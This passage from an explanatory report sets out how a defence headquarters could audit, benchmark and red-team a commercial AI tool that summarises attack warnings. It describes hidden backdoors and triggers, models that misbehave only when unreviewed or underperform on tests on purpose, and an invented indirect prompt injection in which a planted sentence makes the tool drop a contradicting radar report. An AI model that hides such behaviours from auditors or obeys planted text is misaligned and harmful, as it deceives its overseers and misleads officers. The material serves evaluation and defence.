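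A buyer may still need access to the weights. *Expanding External Access* calls query-only methods unreliable for finding backdoors. This is compatible with the AuditBench result, because many of the AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, turn up in ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor may appear only after one exact phrase. The best AuditBench tool also needed control over the raw text sent to the model, which a buyer with only a chat window does not have. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two 2025 exercises with human teams. In one, three of the four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

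Real audits could be harder than AuditBench. The researchers planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. The agent also knew that there was something to find, and it was allowed ten guesses, which is generous.

If the hardest models are a guide, an audit would catch 22% of planted behaviours. Suppose it never raises a false alarm, and the headquarters believes beforehand that there is a 1 in 20 chance of a planted behaviour. A clean result would lower that chance only to about 1 in 25, so it should barely reassure the headquarters, although a positive finding would be a good reason to stop the purchase.

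Auditors have a more promising approach if they can fine-tune the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes briefly training a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of its trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn to show it everywhere sooner than a model that does not.

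The researchers first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean counterparts. With 5% of parameters free to change, the new method distinguished all five pairs. A buyer will rarely have a clean counterpart, so the second experiment mattered more. The researchers trained each model on all five behaviours to see which it learned fastest, and the method identified the right behaviour in four of the five models.

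The method is attractive for the watch floor because the auditor does not need to know the trigger. The auditor must still guess the behaviour, but the errors that matter most are already listed in the specification, so the search could start with omitted contradictions and false "attack" summaries. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with alternatives in a realistic audit, and their largest model had 35 billion parameters.

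An auditor who has the model's weights can also search for the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to extract memorised poisoning examples and rank likely triggers. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes such triggers as difficult to detect.

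A partial result can still help an auditor. In one test from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars. The method never activated the trigger, but it ranked phrases about deployment first, which would narrow the search.

### Section 1513 and its stalled route into contracts

Congress addressed part of this problem in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 and requires DoD to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers the whole system, including source code, weights, training methods, development data and evaluation software. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, theft, insider threats and incident reporting. Its strictest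 requirements, meant for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

The section applies to any company with a DoD contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such AI. It appears to cover the eight companies with classified-network agreements, but may exclude a developer whose model reaches DoD only through a reseller.

DoD is to make the framework binding through its contracting rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or "other similar action". As far as feasible, it must build the framework on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive data. It must also weigh the requirements' security benefits against how much they would slow AI development.

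Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that the law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. DoD does not appear to have published the framework or amended the DFARS by early October. Delay would be normal, since Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* says such rule changes can take two to four years or longer. The companion section 1512 set firmer dates, giving DoD 180 days to write its own AI security policy and requiring a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

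In July 2026 DoD suspended the second phase of CMMC, the scheme that section 1513 was meant to extend. That phase would have required outside assessors to confirm that many contractors complied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracts can require no more than self-assessment during the suspension, and that officials must remove requirements for outside assessment from existing contracts. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that DoD still expects to carry out some assessments itself. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that the scheme was too burdensome for small firms and that a check at one point in time does not equal security. Both complaints seem fair, but neither justifies letting suppliers assess themselves.

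Even a finished framework would cover only part of what an auditor needs to know. It deals with whether someone could steal or tamper with the tool, but a secure tool may still write bad summaries.

### What gets in the auditor's way

Trade secrets are the most familiar obstacle. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition has made AI companies more secretive about their data and designs, which pushes outside auditors towards methods that only query the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes privacy-preserving access to weights. For example, the auditor might run approved tools on the developer's own machines and take away only the results. If a developer refuses this, the buyer can choose a model with public weights or restrict the tool to uses where a hidden fault would do little harm.

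Classification complicates the audit because the developer's engineers may not be cleared to see the watch floor's reports, and the auditor cannot take those reports to the developer's office. A sensible remedy is to have one team examine the commercial model and its records at the developer, and a smaller, cleared team examine the installed tool on the classified network. The teams can compare digital fingerprints of the weights to confirm that they examined the same model. If the headquarters then tunes the model on classified reports, the weights change and the fingerprint no longer matches, so the cleared team has to inspect the model again.

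Resellers are harder to deal with, because a reseller cannot pass on audit rights it does not have. The buyer can refuse any bid in which the developer has not agreed to an audit, or sign a separate agreement with the developer. Congress has not settled how the government's rights apply to firms further down the supply chain. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft defence bill would give the government broader default rights in what it buys, but does not address how they would extend to commercial suppliers and subcontractors.

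Another Senate bill, S. 5601, would at least give DoD more information before an audit, though most of it would come from the suppliers. Senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2026, and it is now in committee. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies that have, or are seeking, at least $100 million in DoD AI contracts. They must also have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did, so a large reseller could not avoid the requirements just because another company trained its model. According to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), contractors would have to disclose who has access to the weights, report past sabotage and evasions of safeguards, and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

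Finally, the buyer has to decide who will do the audit. The developer's own staff usually know a model best, but they have an interest in passing it. Outsiders are more independent, but they tend to have less access, and few are likely to have both a security clearance and skill in machine learning. The buyer should appoint and pay the auditor, and exclude anyone who also advises the supplier. DoD could also clear a shared pool of specialists for all the services, so that each headquarters does not have to find its own.

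AI investigators like the one in AuditBench could extend that pool, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest using capable ones before deployment. But the investigator is also a commercial model. If it came from the same developer as the model in the warning-summary tool, the headquarters would need another investigator to check its findings.

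## Benchmarks for military tasks

After the audit, the headquarters still has to find out how well each bidder's warning-summary tool handles cases its supplier has never seen. A benchmark would let it compare the tools, but few existing ones would suit the watch floor, so it will probably have to build its own. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that the number of benchmarking studies of language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% of them concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity.

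### How to build a mission benchmark

The most detailed public example is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that sells AI testing to DoD and other customers. *MA-Bench* tested twenty language models on mission analysis. In this early step of US military planning, a staff reads everything it has about a crisis and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution.

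Benchmark builders start by breaking the mission into tasks small enough to score. MA-Bench uses twelve, such as listing assumptions, judging risks and identifying what the commander still needs to know. For a tool used on a watch floor, the tasks might include keeping every contradicting report, preserving words like "possible" and pointing out that a radar has stopped reporting. If the benchmark omits the radar task, a tool that fails to point this out will lose no points.

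The builders then need realistic cases. Real planning documents were too sensitive for MA-Bench, so experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as intelligence summaries, orders and legal annexes. They left some reports unconfirmed and let some figures conflict. In one crisis, US forces protect Cuban civilians while planners prepare separately for possible regime change, and a good brief keeps the two apart. The watch floor could use its own past reports, but almost every night in a random month would be quiet, so its testers should include more of the hard cases and record how common each kind is in practice.

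Next comes the scoring, which the builders must fix before they run any model. MA-Bench has 1,257 pass/fail requirements. A brief earns 9, 5 or 2 points for each requirement it meets, depending on importance, and loses 5 or 9 for each listed mistake it makes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The score is:

(points earned − points lost) ÷ total points available

Suppose a brief could earn 9, 9 and 5 points, and it earns one 9 and the 5. Its score is 14/23, or 0.61. If it also makes one 9-point mistake, the score falls to 5/23, or 0.22.

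Marking a thousand briefs this way would take people a long time, so another language model did it. To check this judge, four qualified planners marked a sample of 190 items. On items where a majority of the planners agreed, the judge matched the majority 78% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54. The planners' average kappa with one another was 0.43, so the judge agreed with the planners about as well as another planner would, on a task where planners often disagree.

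However, the judge's kappa fell to 0.21 on the most serious mistakes. The planners also agreed less on mistakes than on other items, and their notes suggest this was partly because the wording was confusing. A false "attack" summary on the watch floor is a serious mistake of this kind, so officers should mark those items themselves, even if software marks the rest.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Officers can provide a human baseline by doing the same cases without the tool. Testers can also run a freely downloadable model as an open-model baseline, which shows whether the bidder's product is better than what the buyer could get for little money. In MA-Bench, the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.505 and the best model overall, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.574. MA-Bench has no human baseline because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so we can't tell whether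 a competent staff would score above or below 0.574. That reason doesn't apply to watch-floor tasks, since an officer can summarise a set of reports in minutes.

Finally, the builders should report how uncertain the scores are. The 95% intervals in MA-Bench extend about 0.08 either side of each score, even with 1,257 requirements. This is because the requirements come from only ten crises, and a model that misunderstands one crisis fails many of its requirements. The main group of sixteen models scored between 0.30 and 0.57, so the benchmark can separate the best from the worst but not models ranked next to each other. The watch floor would have the same problem if it wrote 5,000 cases as variations on 200 originals. Showing that a very rare error is rare enough takes far more cases still.

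The MA-Bench results are discouraging for anyone buying a summary tool. Models met 58% of the requirements whose answer appeared in a single document, but only 33% of those whose answer they had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. An officer who checked each sentence of a summary against its source would miss most of these failures, because that check doesn't show what the summary left out.

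### False alarms, missed attacks and confidence

A single score leaves out too much about how well a tool gives warnings. In an invented example, the headquarters runs a tool on 2,000 cases, and three experienced officers have already agreed that 400 of them show an attack.

| | Officers found an attack (400 cases) | Officers found no attack (1,600 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool reported an attack | 392 | 4 |
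| Tool reported no attack | 8 | 1,596 |

The false alarm rate, the share of no-attack cases in which the tool reports an attack, is 4/1,600, or 1 in 400. The missed detection rate, the share of attack cases in which it reports none, is 8/400, or 1 in 50. The tool is right in 1,988 of 2,000 cases, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 99.4% accuracy. But the specification allows only one false alarm in 10,000 no-attack cases, and the tool produces 25 times as many. On a watch floor that handles 20 cases a day, it would produce a false alarm about every 20 days.

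Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. A tool that never reported an attack would be right in 80% of these cases and in nearly 100% of cases on a real watch floor. The specification therefore limits each kind of error separately.

Many tools also attach a confidence figure to their output. A tool is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks 200 summaries as 90% certain, about 180 should be correct. If only 140 are, the tool is overconfident, which is dangerous when a busy officer uses the figure to decide which original reports to open.

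A tool that is well calibrated on a benchmark may not be well calibrated in service. In the table, 392 of the 396 "attack" summaries are correct, so a tool that assigned each one a 99% probability of being correct would be well calibrated. Now suppose that only one real case in 100,000 is an attack, or about one attack every 14 years at 20 cases a day. With the same software and error rates, the tool would raise about 250 false alarms for each real attack. Less than 1% of its "attack" summaries would then be correct, even if it still assigned each one a 99% probability.

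### From CDAO's framework to Mystic Depot

DoD has tried to build its own benchmarks since at least February 2024. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divided testing into four levels: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the system with its users, and the whole in a realistic mission against a realistic adversary. Benchmarks mainly test the model alone. A tool that summarises perfectly on a benchmark might still fail inside a larger system because the watch floor's software cuts off long reports.

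The same month, Scale AI announced that it would develop benchmark tests for CDAO, tailored to DoD's uses of language models. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the company tests image recognition by comparing a model's labels with a correct answer. It could not simply reuse this method because a language model can give five broadly accurate answers whose wording gives them different meanings. The plan included having DoD insiders help write "holdout datasets", which testers keep out of a model's training.

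This work did not give DoD a lasting benchmark system. *CDAO Seeking Solutions to Test Gen AI for Defense Use Cases* (Smith, 2024) reported that seven months later CDAO was again asking companies for ways to test generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes the pilot programmes as encouraging but too ad hoc and narrow, and recommends that DoD take over the lead from vendors.

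On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published a solicitation called Mystic Depot. They asked for benchmarks and for an evaluation harness, the software that feeds cases to a model, collects its answers and scores them. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the harness must run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on machines with no outside connection. It should simulate failing networks, launch automated attacks on the model and keep monitoring models over time. It should also let experts compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

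The solicitation's requirements for benchmarks resemble the steps that MA-Bench followed. Executive Gov, a news site on federal contracting, reports that they include breaking capabilities into measurable tasks, writing realistic scenarios, setting clear scoring criteria and establishing baselines with open models. Vendors also have to explain how they would stop bidders from gaming the tests. Peck, a Defense News correspondent, adds that the harness must not systematically favor any vendor or type of model.

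Companies had 13 days to respond. DoD does not appear to have announced a winner by October 2026, though it may have made an award without publicity. In January, Striveworks, a Texas software company, won Army work on testing AI models through a separate small-business programme.

Even a good harness needs people to run it and write new cases. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing DoD's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A presidential memorandum in June ordered standard testing methods, but a War on the Rocks commentary says Congress has yet to fund the work. Meanwhile, it says, DoD relies on benchmarks provided by vendors, which it calls "rent-a-bench". This gives vendors a say in how DoD measures their products.

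### What Maven's 60% means

Public scores for fielded military systems are rare. As of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time and human analysts 84% in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to War on the Rocks. Including the analysts was good practice, since Maven's score would be hard to interpret without theirs.

The commentary still leaves out most of what a buyer would need, including how many images the corps used, which objects they showed, the weather and the time allowed. With only 100 images, the 60% would be uncertain by about 10 points either way, although a 24-point gap would still be unlikely to arise by chance. A bigger problem is that the figure combines different errors. A model that misses four launchers in ten and one that often mistakes lorries for launchers could both score 60%, but only the second would put many nonexistent launchers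 on a commander's map.

The figures are also too old to describe the version of Maven that US forces used against Iran in 2026, since the models and the platform have changed. According to the commentary, DoD has no independent benchmark that could show whether the gap has closed. The 2024 result is therefore a good reason to demand a new test.

### Why a good score can mislead

Models can do well on a benchmark because they have already seen the answers. This has undermined SWE-bench, a popular test of whether models can fix real faults in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version that developers had widely used to compare coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

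The audit also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which were the most likely to be faulty, so the share among the rest may well be lower. A buyer cannot assume that faulty items, which make strong models look weak, will cancel out leaked items that make weak models look strong.

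Military benchmarks can also contain errors and end up in training data. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had to reword five items in MA-Bench, restore one and correct thirteen that scored mistakes the wrong way round. They wrote their crises from scratch, so no model could have memorised them. But they have now published every document and requirement, which helps other researchers check the work and also lets developers train on it. An armed force that adopted MA-Bench as an acceptance test today could not rule out that next year's models had been trained on it.

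The watch floor should keep its test cases secret. If testers send the cases to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier has a copy, so the headquarters should run the tool on its own network. It should also replace cases after a few rounds, because suppliers can learn from repeated feedback even if they never see a question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, offers a partial example. It is launching a programme that will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). However, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety.

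Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between developers, but the higher score is closer to what a customer might get from a product that includes OpenAI's features.

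Smaller choices also changed the scores in MA-Bench. Removing the 3,000-word limit raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.123, more than the gap between many of the models. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence, apparently because of their military subject. Without those nine, it would have scored level with Claude Opus 5. The headquarters should therefore use one neutral harness to compare bids, then test the chosen tool as the supplier will deliver it, with its database, filters and length limits.

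The hardest weakness to fix is that the tasks may not represent the mission. Several military benchmarks mostly test knowledge. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and *SALUTE* (2026) has multiple-choice and open questions about doctrine and news. An officer needs this knowledge, but she could pass both tests and still miss a contradiction during a night shift. *WARBENCH* (2026) criticises earlier military benchmarks for assuming perfect intelligence and ignoring time limits. Good results on one task may also reveal little about performance on another. According to War on the Rocks, leading models tested on HalluLens invented facts in roughly 27% to 85% of short factual queries.

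CSIS proposes testing models like junior staff officers, on whether they understand a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. It also recommends uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the tool. Its own work on how models choose between escalation and cooperation in crises is one example of such testing. These aims are sensible, but a more realistic test is harder to score, as the disagreements among MA-Bench's planners show. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also haven't yet shown that a higher score means a better mission analysis. They say experts would have to judge whole briefs against the documents to establish this.

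### Using benchmarks as a screen

Despite these weaknesses, benchmarks are useful for rejecting tools. A tool that leaves out obvious contradictions in well-written reports is unlikely to do better with garbled ones during a crisis. The headquarters can discover this in an afternoon, before officers spend weeks on trials. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because the real reports may be harder, so it should only qualify the tool for the next test.

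The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends running such tests before a contract is awarded and requiring vendors to take part. Screening is one of the few kinds of test quick enough to meet DoD's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models. Once the test cases and harness exist, testers can rerun them overnight on each new version and examine any error rate that has risen.

The cut-off should be loose enough to allow for the benchmark's faults. If the headquarters rejected every tool but the top scorer, differences within MA-Bench's margins of error could decide the contract. It would do better to set a maximum for each error rate and have officers read the failed cases before it rejects a bid, because the answer key may be wrong in some of them.

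## Red-teaming against an enemy's interference

Suppose a warning-summary tool passes the headquarters' benchmark. The benchmark contains no reports written to fool the tool, but in a crisis an enemy might send it some. A red team looks for ways to fool the tool before the enemy finds them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy.

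### A red-team exercise from start to finish

The exercise begins by describing who the attacker is, what it can reach and what it wants. For the watch floor, the attacker might be a foreign intelligence service. It knows from press reports which commercial model the tool uses, and it can put any text into radio messages it expects the headquarters to intercept, but it cannot log in to the watch floor's network. If its government is planning an attack, it wants the tool to omit reports that would reveal the plan. If its government hopes to discredit the warning system, it might instead want the tool to produce a false "attack" summary. The red team should try to cause both errors.

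RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the UK Foreign Office, warns that attacks on military AI could undermine strategic stability as armed forces rely more on AI for decisions. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* finds that the vulnerabilities are of the same kind as existing cyber risks, but that interference matters more once operations depend on AI. On that view, a red team can reasonably start with ordinary security practice.

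Next, the headquarters decides how much to tell the team. If the team has the model's weights, it can find flaws faster by calculating which inputs are likely to mislead the model, but a real enemy without the weights might never find the same flaws. If the weights are public, the enemy can get them too. If the team knows only what the enemy probably knows, its findings are more realistic, but it may miss flaws that a better-informed enemy would exploit. The headquarters could give one team full access, then ask a second team to reproduce the worst attacks without it.

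Written rules then set out what the team may touch, how long it has and who can stop the test. When the tool is used for missile warning, the most important rule is that the team works on a copy with no connection to the live system, so that nobody can mistake a planted missile report for a real warning.

People and programs search for weaknesses in different ways. A former watch officer knows what a plausible intercepted message looks like and which report an enemy would most want to hide. A program can rewrite her best fake message 5,000 times overnight and flag every summary that left the report out. The team keeps even its failed attempts, because they may work against a later version of the tool.

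The team grades each successful attack by the harm it could do, the access it requires, how reliably it works and whether an officer would notice it. An attack that hides a radar report one time in five is far more serious than one that misspells a place name every time.

The supplier then repairs the tool, and the team repeats the original attack before trying new versions of it. Testers also rerun the benchmark, since a change that blocks an attack may make the tool discard genuine reports. Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking every finding, ranking it by risk and checking that the repair causes no new problems. They argue that red-teaming without these steps is merely performative.

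### Sensors, documents and connected tools

An enemy can mislead a recognition model by altering what its sensors pick up, for example with a printed pattern on a vehicle or with electronic interference. Researchers have demonstrated many such attacks, but mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the images and often had the model's weights. In the field, angle, glare, weather and distance keep changing. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on how well the attacks work. DARPA is DoD's agency for advanced research, and SABER is its programme for red-teaming battlefield AI.

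Language models have a different weakness. They receive both their instructions and the documents they work on as text, so they may obey a sentence in a document as if their user had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An enemy can use it without breaking into any system, as long as its document reaches the model.

A document can also mislead an AI model without giving it instructions. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a network of pro-Russian websites that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Researchers found popular chatbots citing sites associated with the network. A filter that might catch a hidden instruction could miss a plausible lie, because the lie looks much like any other report.

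The damage from an attack depends partly on what else the model can do. In one experiment that ExecutiveGov cites, planted text led ChatGPT to leak personal data from a connected Google Drive account. The warning-summary tool can search a database of past reports. If it can only read those reports and display a page, a successful attack spoils only that page. If it can also send messages, the same attack could leak secrets or spread a false warning to other headquarters. The red team should list every action the tool can take and ask what an enemy could do with it. Removing an action that the watch floor doesn't need is usually easier than defending it.

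The team can also test what happens if an enemy has poisoned the training data, and attack the links between components. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER is meant to test whether the laboratory attacks work on military equipment in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown. DARPA plans two exercises over 24 months, each with four experiments. In the first exercise, the red team will try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it will try to make drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strike.

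The red team gets no passwords, model weights or ready-made way in before an attack. It may hack a vehicle's sensors to misdirect its steering but may not take over the steering directly, because that would not test the AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will compare different levels of access and examine how easily defenders notice an attack.

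DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that reflect their importance. A higher score means a more effective red team. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above its starting value by the ninth month of each exercise.

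Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 12, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and each weight is one third, the score is 2. If better tools then halve the time and cost, to 0.25 and 0.2, the score rises to about 2.9. That exceeds the 40% target, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The formula suits a programme that wants to build a good red team. A buyer of the vehicle would need to see P separately, along with the conditions in which the team measured it.

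The work is at an early stage. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reprints the notice of a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the schedule runs from the February award, the ground-vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and will end around February 2027, and the drone exercise will end around November 2027.

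As of early October 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results. Buyers elsewhere may see few even later, because some of the work is secret and participants need DARPA's approval to publish. SABER also excludes language models, so it will not directly show how safe a warning-summary tool is. It may still influence how DoD tests such tools, since DOT&E is one of its partners.

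### What 800 findings in military medicine mean

CDAO has published only an outline of the results of a red-team exercise on language models. In autumn 2024 it worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence to examine two possible uses in military medicine: summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services took part, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

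The participants were volunteers and used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. They compared three popular models, whose names the organisers hid to prevent bias, a DoD spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare*. In an exercise that spring, CDAO had instead offered a financial bounty, according to OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

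The autumn exercise produced more than 800 findings of what DoD called "potential vulnerabilities and biases". Perez, a reporter at MeriTalk, described these as more than 800 vulnerabilities, dropping "potential" much as the language model did in the earlier nuclear briefing example. DoD said some of the biases concerned demographics but gave little other detail.

The number does not show how serious the findings were. One might be a summary that left out a drug allergy and another a slightly patronising answer. DoD also did not say how many findings were duplicates, how the findings were split between the models or how many attempts the participants made. Participants averaged about four findings each, so inviting 400 people might have doubled the total even with the same models.

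A civilian exercise gave more useful figures. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 participants wrote 376 different prompts and received 1,504 responses, of which 20.1% were inappropriate. That rate still doesn't measure how often a doctor would get an inappropriate answer, because the participants were trying to provoke one. But other researchers can rerun the same prompts on new models. When the organisers did this, 21.5% of the responses that had been appropriate with GPT-3.5 were inappropriate with updated models. This is a good reason to retest after every update.

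CDAO also said its exercise would produce benchmark datasets for judging future products, and that it was writing a playbook to help other parts of DoD run similar exercises. The datasets may be more valuable than the count, because a buyer could use them to check whether a new product repeats a known mistake.

### Why a finding is not a failure rate

A red team can prove with a single example that a flaw exists, but it can't tell how often the flaw will cause trouble in service, because it picks inputs that are likely to expose it. Suppose the team makes 1,000 attempts to hide a contradicting report and 12 succeed. The headquarters can't compare that 1.2% with its omission threshold of 1 in 1,000, because a more skilful team might have succeeded 300 times, and an enemy that found one reliable attack would use it every time.

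The chance that an enemy misleads the watch officer in this way is:

chance that the enemy tries × chance that its text reaches the tool × chance that the text misleads the tool × chance that the officer misses the error

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The red team can repeat one attack many times to estimate how often that text misleads the tool. A trial with crews can estimate how often officers miss the error. No test can establish how likely the enemy is to try the attack, and that likelihood may rise if the enemy learns that the attack works.

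If the team finds nothing, the tool may be sound, or the team may have lacked time or skill. The headquarters could hire two teams to work separately, then compare the flaws they find. If each team finds 20 flaws and 16 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16, or 25. If only 2 are the same, the estimate is 200. The true total is probably higher, because the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams will find the obvious ones.

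For these reasons, red-teaming works best as part of TEVV. In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Spring and Bawa treat it as part of AI TEVV, which they place within the software testing that engineers have practised for more than four decades. They argue that AI's unpredictability doesn't rule out those methods, since ordinary software can be unpredictable too. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault depended on the order in which operations ran, and such faults are often hard to reproduce.

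The comparison is fair for finding faults but less so for repairing them. Programmers can eventually fix the faulty lines of code, but a language model may have no such line to fix, and retraining it can change its behaviour elsewhere. The red team therefore needs the rest of TEVV, including a specification that defines failure and a benchmark to check each repair.

### Testing the whole system and its users

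Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teams only test a finished model for bad outputs, though many failures come from how people, software and the model work together. They want red teams to examine a project at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the job needs AI and what the system must never do. At design, it would ask whether users might rely on the system too much.

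Suppose an enemy sends a watch floor hundreds of trivial but alarming messages in an hour. The AI tool summarises them accurately, but they fill its one-page summary and crowd out the only report with evidence against an attack. Or suppose officers going off shift paste the summary into their handover notes, which removes the links to the original reports. A red team that only typed prompts into the model would miss both problems. To find them, it would have to watch officers at work and attack the whole system, including the way they use the tool.

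Majumdar and colleagues argue for their proposal but do not test it, and they acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI. The proposal is also hard to write into a contract, because a buyer of a finished product arrives too late to question its early design, and a red team told to "test everything" has no sensible place to stop. The headquarters can leave the earlier stages of development to the audit and have the red team concentrate on how officers will use the tool on the watch floor.

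### How a finding should change the decision

The headquarters should decide before the exercise which findings would stop the purchase. Otherwise the supplier, and any officials who want the tool soon, will have a reason to call each of those findings unrealistic. A sensible rule for this tool would be to refuse any version that an enemy could cause to hide a contradicting report just by sending a message.

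In this invented example, the red team finds that a sentence planted in an intercepted message makes the tool leave out a radar report that contradicts an attack warning. In a short trial, seven of ten officers fail to notice the omission. The supplier adds a filter that removes text resembling an instruction. When that proves inadequate, the supplier redesigns the tool to summarise each report separately, so that one message can't affect how the model treats another.

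| Version | Original attack, 50 tries | Reworded attacks, 400 tries | Omissions on the ordinary benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As delivered | 46 succeed | 210 succeed | 1 in 1,500 |
| With a filter | None succeed | 90 succeed | 1 in 1,400 |
| Reports summarised separately | None succeed | None succeed | 1 in 600 |

The filter blocks the original attack but lets through 90 of 400 reworded variations, so a retest with only the original attack would have passed the filtered version. The redesigned version resists every attack the team tried, but it exceeds the specification's limit of 1 omission in 1,000 because the model no longer has information about which reports contradict one another. The headquarters should accept none of the three versions for the intended use.

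The finding also changes the assurance case. The claim about omissions rested on the argument that the test cases resemble the reports the watch floor receives. That argument no longer holds for any report whose wording an enemy can choose, however well the tool does on the benchmark.

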